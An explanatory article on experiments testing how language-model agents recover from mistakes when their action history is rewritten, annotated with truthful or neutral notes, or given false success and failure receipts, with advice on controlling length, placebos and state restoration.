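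The stored error was the same in all four versions, and only the record differed.

| Version | What the model reads | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The wrong choice | 50.1% |
| Rewritten | The correct choice, as the agent's own completed action | 43.7% |
| Neutral note | The original and a note without information | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | The original and a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |

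The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the neutral note (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). Rewriting the record lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the original record (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9), although the rewritten record also contains the correct value.

Length can't explain these differences. In a sampled state, the original and rewritten records each had 391 messages and 114,321 tokens, and the two records with notes each had 392 messages and 114,449 tokens, about 0.1% more. The researchers matched the lengths with padding that adds no information, such as a long row of the letter "a" in the neutral note. They counted tokens with a single tokenizer, so the match may be slightly off for a model that divides text differently.

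Someone who used the running-total method here would subtract recovery with the faulty history from recovery with the error-free one and get 43.7 − 50.1 = −6.4 points. At face value, reading a mistake would seem to make an agent better. A more plausible reading is that the visible mistake helped the models find something they still had to fix. If so, the result combines two effects:

−6.4 = harm avoided by hiding the mistake − cost of not knowing about it.

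If hiding the mistake avoided 2 points of harm, the missing information did 8.4 points of harm. If hiding it avoided none, the missing information did 6.4. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the negative result is not evidence against self-conditioning.

### Where the models lost accuracy

Of the 6.4 points lost, 2.3 come from the slot with the error. This loss is understandable, because a model that reads that a slot is correct has little reason to check it. The other 4.1 points come from slots not mentioned in the edit, and Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues have no explanation for them. The edit may have left a contradiction in the record, because it replaced one call and its receipt but kept any earlier reasoning in favour of the wrong candidate.

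The loss on the other slots is also weak evidence against self-conditioning in the strict sense. If the visible mistake had made the models more error-prone in general, hiding it should have improved their results on those slots, but the results got worse. The evidence is weak because the edit removed one mistake from a history of almost 400 messages, while the runs that Sinha and colleagues edited could contain dozens of wrong totals.

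Most of the truthful note's 15.2-point gain also came from the slot it named, which contributed 11.6 points. In the 47 states where that slot didn't count towards the score, the note had no clear effect on average (−1.4 points, interval −6.7 to 3.2). In those states, Sonnet did 10.6 points worse with the note and GPT-5.5 did 7.8 points better.

A separate set of runs on the same states tested shorter notes. A note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original record, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the error but gave no replacement raised it by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the models benefited mainly from getting the correct value, and much less from being told about the mistake.

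### Repairing the world as well

In another experiment on the 319 states, the researchers edited the record, the world or both. The table gives the change in recovery, in percentage points, relative to the state where both contain the error. We calculated the last row by adding the published effects, but it has no published interval.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Average of the two | GPT-5.6 Sol |
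|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the record only | −6.0 | −5.1 | −5.5 | −11.6 |
| Repair the world only | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +2.5 |
| Do both | −3.1 | +5.9 | +1.4 | −5.0 |

An experimenter who corrected only the record would find that removing the mistake lowered performance by 5.5 points on average. Correcting both the record and the world would raise it slightly. The difference arises because rewriting the record lowered performance by 3.9 points less (0.6 to 7.2) when the world matched it. That interval includes differences below 3 points, which the researchers had decided in advance would be too small to matter in practice.

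The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because both GPT models did worse with the rewritten record even after the repair, when the record was true. A contradiction with earlier reasoning might also explain this, since repairing the world doesn't remove the contradiction. A rewritten history may therefore be a poor substitute for one in which the agent never made the mistake.

The researchers also tested whether it matters which slot a false claim of success is about. They rewrote the record for one of two wrong slots and repaired one of the two in the world. Recovery on other slots was 4.6 points higher when both edits concerned the same slot (97.5% interval 3.0 to 6.3). None of the records contained the answers for those other slots, so the models couldn't have copied them. But the effect came almost entirely from the slot that usually comes later in the task, and the experiment ended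 with 4,068 of its 4,320 planned runs.

### One receipt in two worlds

The second main experiment uses AppWorld, the set of simulated applications in which Min and colleagues tested compressed histories. The agent writes Python code to carry out requests such as sending messages or creating drafts. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 65 tasks and froze each run after its first successful change to the application data, provided the task was still unfinished.

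They then varied the receipt for the last action and the state of the database independently. The receipt was either the original confirmation or an error message stating that no data had changed. The database was as it had been either before or after the action. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from every combination, giving 65 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,040 runs. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

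| | Change absent from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Failure receipt | 45.4% (true) | 38.5% (false) |
| Success receipt | 28.5% (false) | 48.8% (true) |

A success receipt lowered success by 16.9 points (9.6 to 24.6) when the change was absent and raised it by 10.4 points (3.5 to 17.7) when the change was present. An experimenter who averaged the two results would find a loss of only about 3 points and might conclude that the receipt has little effect.

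The models did check the world to some extent. After a success receipt, they sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the change was absent and in 10% when it was present. Repeating the request is sensible in the first case but can do harm in the second. In 40 of the tasks, the frozen action had added a row to the database. After a false failure receipt, Sonnet added an exact copy of the row in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 19% and 11%.

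When the model created the duplicate rows, it did what its record implied, although a simple error count could make this look like a decline in competence. Gumaan's small agents, by contrast, repeated calls that the record correctly marked as failed. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether the record was accurate before scoring a repeated call as a new error.

The two true combinations roughly show how much a visible failure hurts performance when nothing misleads the agent. The model succeeded 45.4% of the time after a true failure and 48.8% after a true success, even though it still had to make the change itself after the failure. This small gap suggests that reading one failure does little harm, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of a record with twenty failures.

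Six more models continued from the same frozen states. A success receipt helped more when the change was present, by amounts ranging from 2 points for GPT-4o-mini to 62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the eight models whose 95% interval for this difference included zero. It repeated the request in more than half of runs in every combination, so the receipt may have had little effect on its behavior.

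### What else differs between the conditions

The truthful note and the rewritten record differ in more than truth. The note comes at the end of the context under the user's name, leaves the wrong choice visible and makes clear that work remains. The rewritten record is in the middle of the context under the agent's own name and makes the slot look finished. To isolate the effect of truth, the experimenters would also need to test a false note and a truthful edit of the agent's own action. The AppWorld receipts have a similar problem, because only the failure receipt comments on the state of the data.

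How a model treats a wrong claim could depend heavily on who appears to have made it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared as their own thought. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found a less consistent effect for wrong hints. With identical wording, one model adopted the hint 7 points more often when it came from the user than when it came from the assistant, and another adopted it 7 points less often.

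Changing even the placement of a message without changing anything else is difficult. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) moves an error report from the tool's message into the user's message, with and without added guidance. The move also deletes the failed exchange from the history, so it changes what the model can read as well as where the report appears.

Most of the models in these experiments continued another model's work. In the grid task, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna made the mistakes. In AppWorld, only GPT-5.5 continued its own runs. Another model's mistakes, like planted totals, may not affect a model in the same way as its own mistakes.

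The 24-step limit could also affect the results of the grid task. The runs used every step 71% of the time, ranging from 60% with the truthful note to 80% with the rewritten record. A model that uses steps to discover that its record is false may run out of steps before it can fix the grid. But the limit doesn't seem to create the main result. After six steps, when more than 92% of the runs in every version were still going, the benefit of the truthful note already exceeded that of the rewritten record by 26 points. By step 24, the difference had shrunk to 22 points. In AppWorld, the 30-step limit stopped only 4 of the 1,040 runs.

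### When an empty message helps

An added note can change an agent's behaviour even if it contains no useful information. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step where an agent went wrong by adding a hint at a suspected step, rerunning the agent and checking whether the outcome changes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues report that the agents reached a correct result 78.7% of the time with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo and 35.6% with no hint.

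Without the placebo runs, the hint would seem to add 43.1 points (78.7 − 35.6). The placebo alone added 10.7 points (46.3 − 35.6), about a quarter of that. Perhaps any interruption prompts an agent to look at its work again. Part of the placebo's gain may also come from a difference in temperature, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp report was 0.2 in the placebo runs and 0 in the ordinary repair runs.

The effect of neutral notes varied in the experiments by Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues. In the grid task, the note changed recovery by 0.4 points (interval −1.4 to 2.3). In a separate set of AppWorld runs, a similar note raised Sonnet's success by 6.7 points (2.4 to 12.1) but had no clear effect on two other models. An experimenter therefore has to test the neutral note against the untouched record for each model and task.

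The wording around the information also needs to be controlled. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small code models repair their programs, includes a comparison that changes only the facts in the feedback and keeps the source code, instruction, template and number of bullet points fixed. The grid experiment matched its two notes less closely. The truthful note was a specific correction, while the neutral one was mostly a row of letters, so the models may also have responded to how natural or authoritative the text looked.

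### Restoring the state before changing it

A comparison of two records is reliable only if the states used for it were restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent in a version of the grid task where tool calls sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each and compared the copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of the calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

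The saved files were identical, but they didn't include the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls would fail. Each copy started the sequence from the beginning, while the original run was already partway through it. Saving that position removed every divergence. The final grade was the same in all the runs, so an experimenter who checked only the grade would have missed the problem.

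Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues checked their method by comparing five restored copies with an uninterrupted run, all under a scripted agent. All six ended identically in all 200 grid states and all 20 AppWorld states. In AppWorld, however, restoring a run doesn't bring back the variables in the agent's Python session. Every condition there starts with a fresh session, so none shows how the agent would have continued without the interruption.

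To test how an agent's history affects its behavior, experimenters should first save the record, the state of the environment and anything else that affects the next step, then compare restored copies with the original run. A hosted model may give different replies to identical requests, so they should run several continuations for each condition.

Next, the experimenter should pad the versions of the record to the same number of messages and the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's tokenizer. The experiment should also include the untouched record to show whether the padding itself has an effect.

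The experimenter can then leave the damaged environment as it is and change only the record the agent sees: the original history, a history rewritten to remove the errors, a neutral note or a truthful note. This tests how the agent responds to different accounts of the same problem. It can't isolate self-conditioning, because the error-free history is false.

Finally, the experimenter should restore the world to a correct state and compare two true records of equal length. In one, the agent makes several mistakes and repairs them all. In the other, it acts correctly from the start, and neutral filler makes up the difference in length. In both conditions, the agent then faces the same world with an accurate record of what remains to be done. The agent may learn something useful from the repairs, which would hide some of the harm from the mistakes. But if it makes more new errors on unrelated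 work after the record with mistakes, neither length nor a damaged world can explain the difference.
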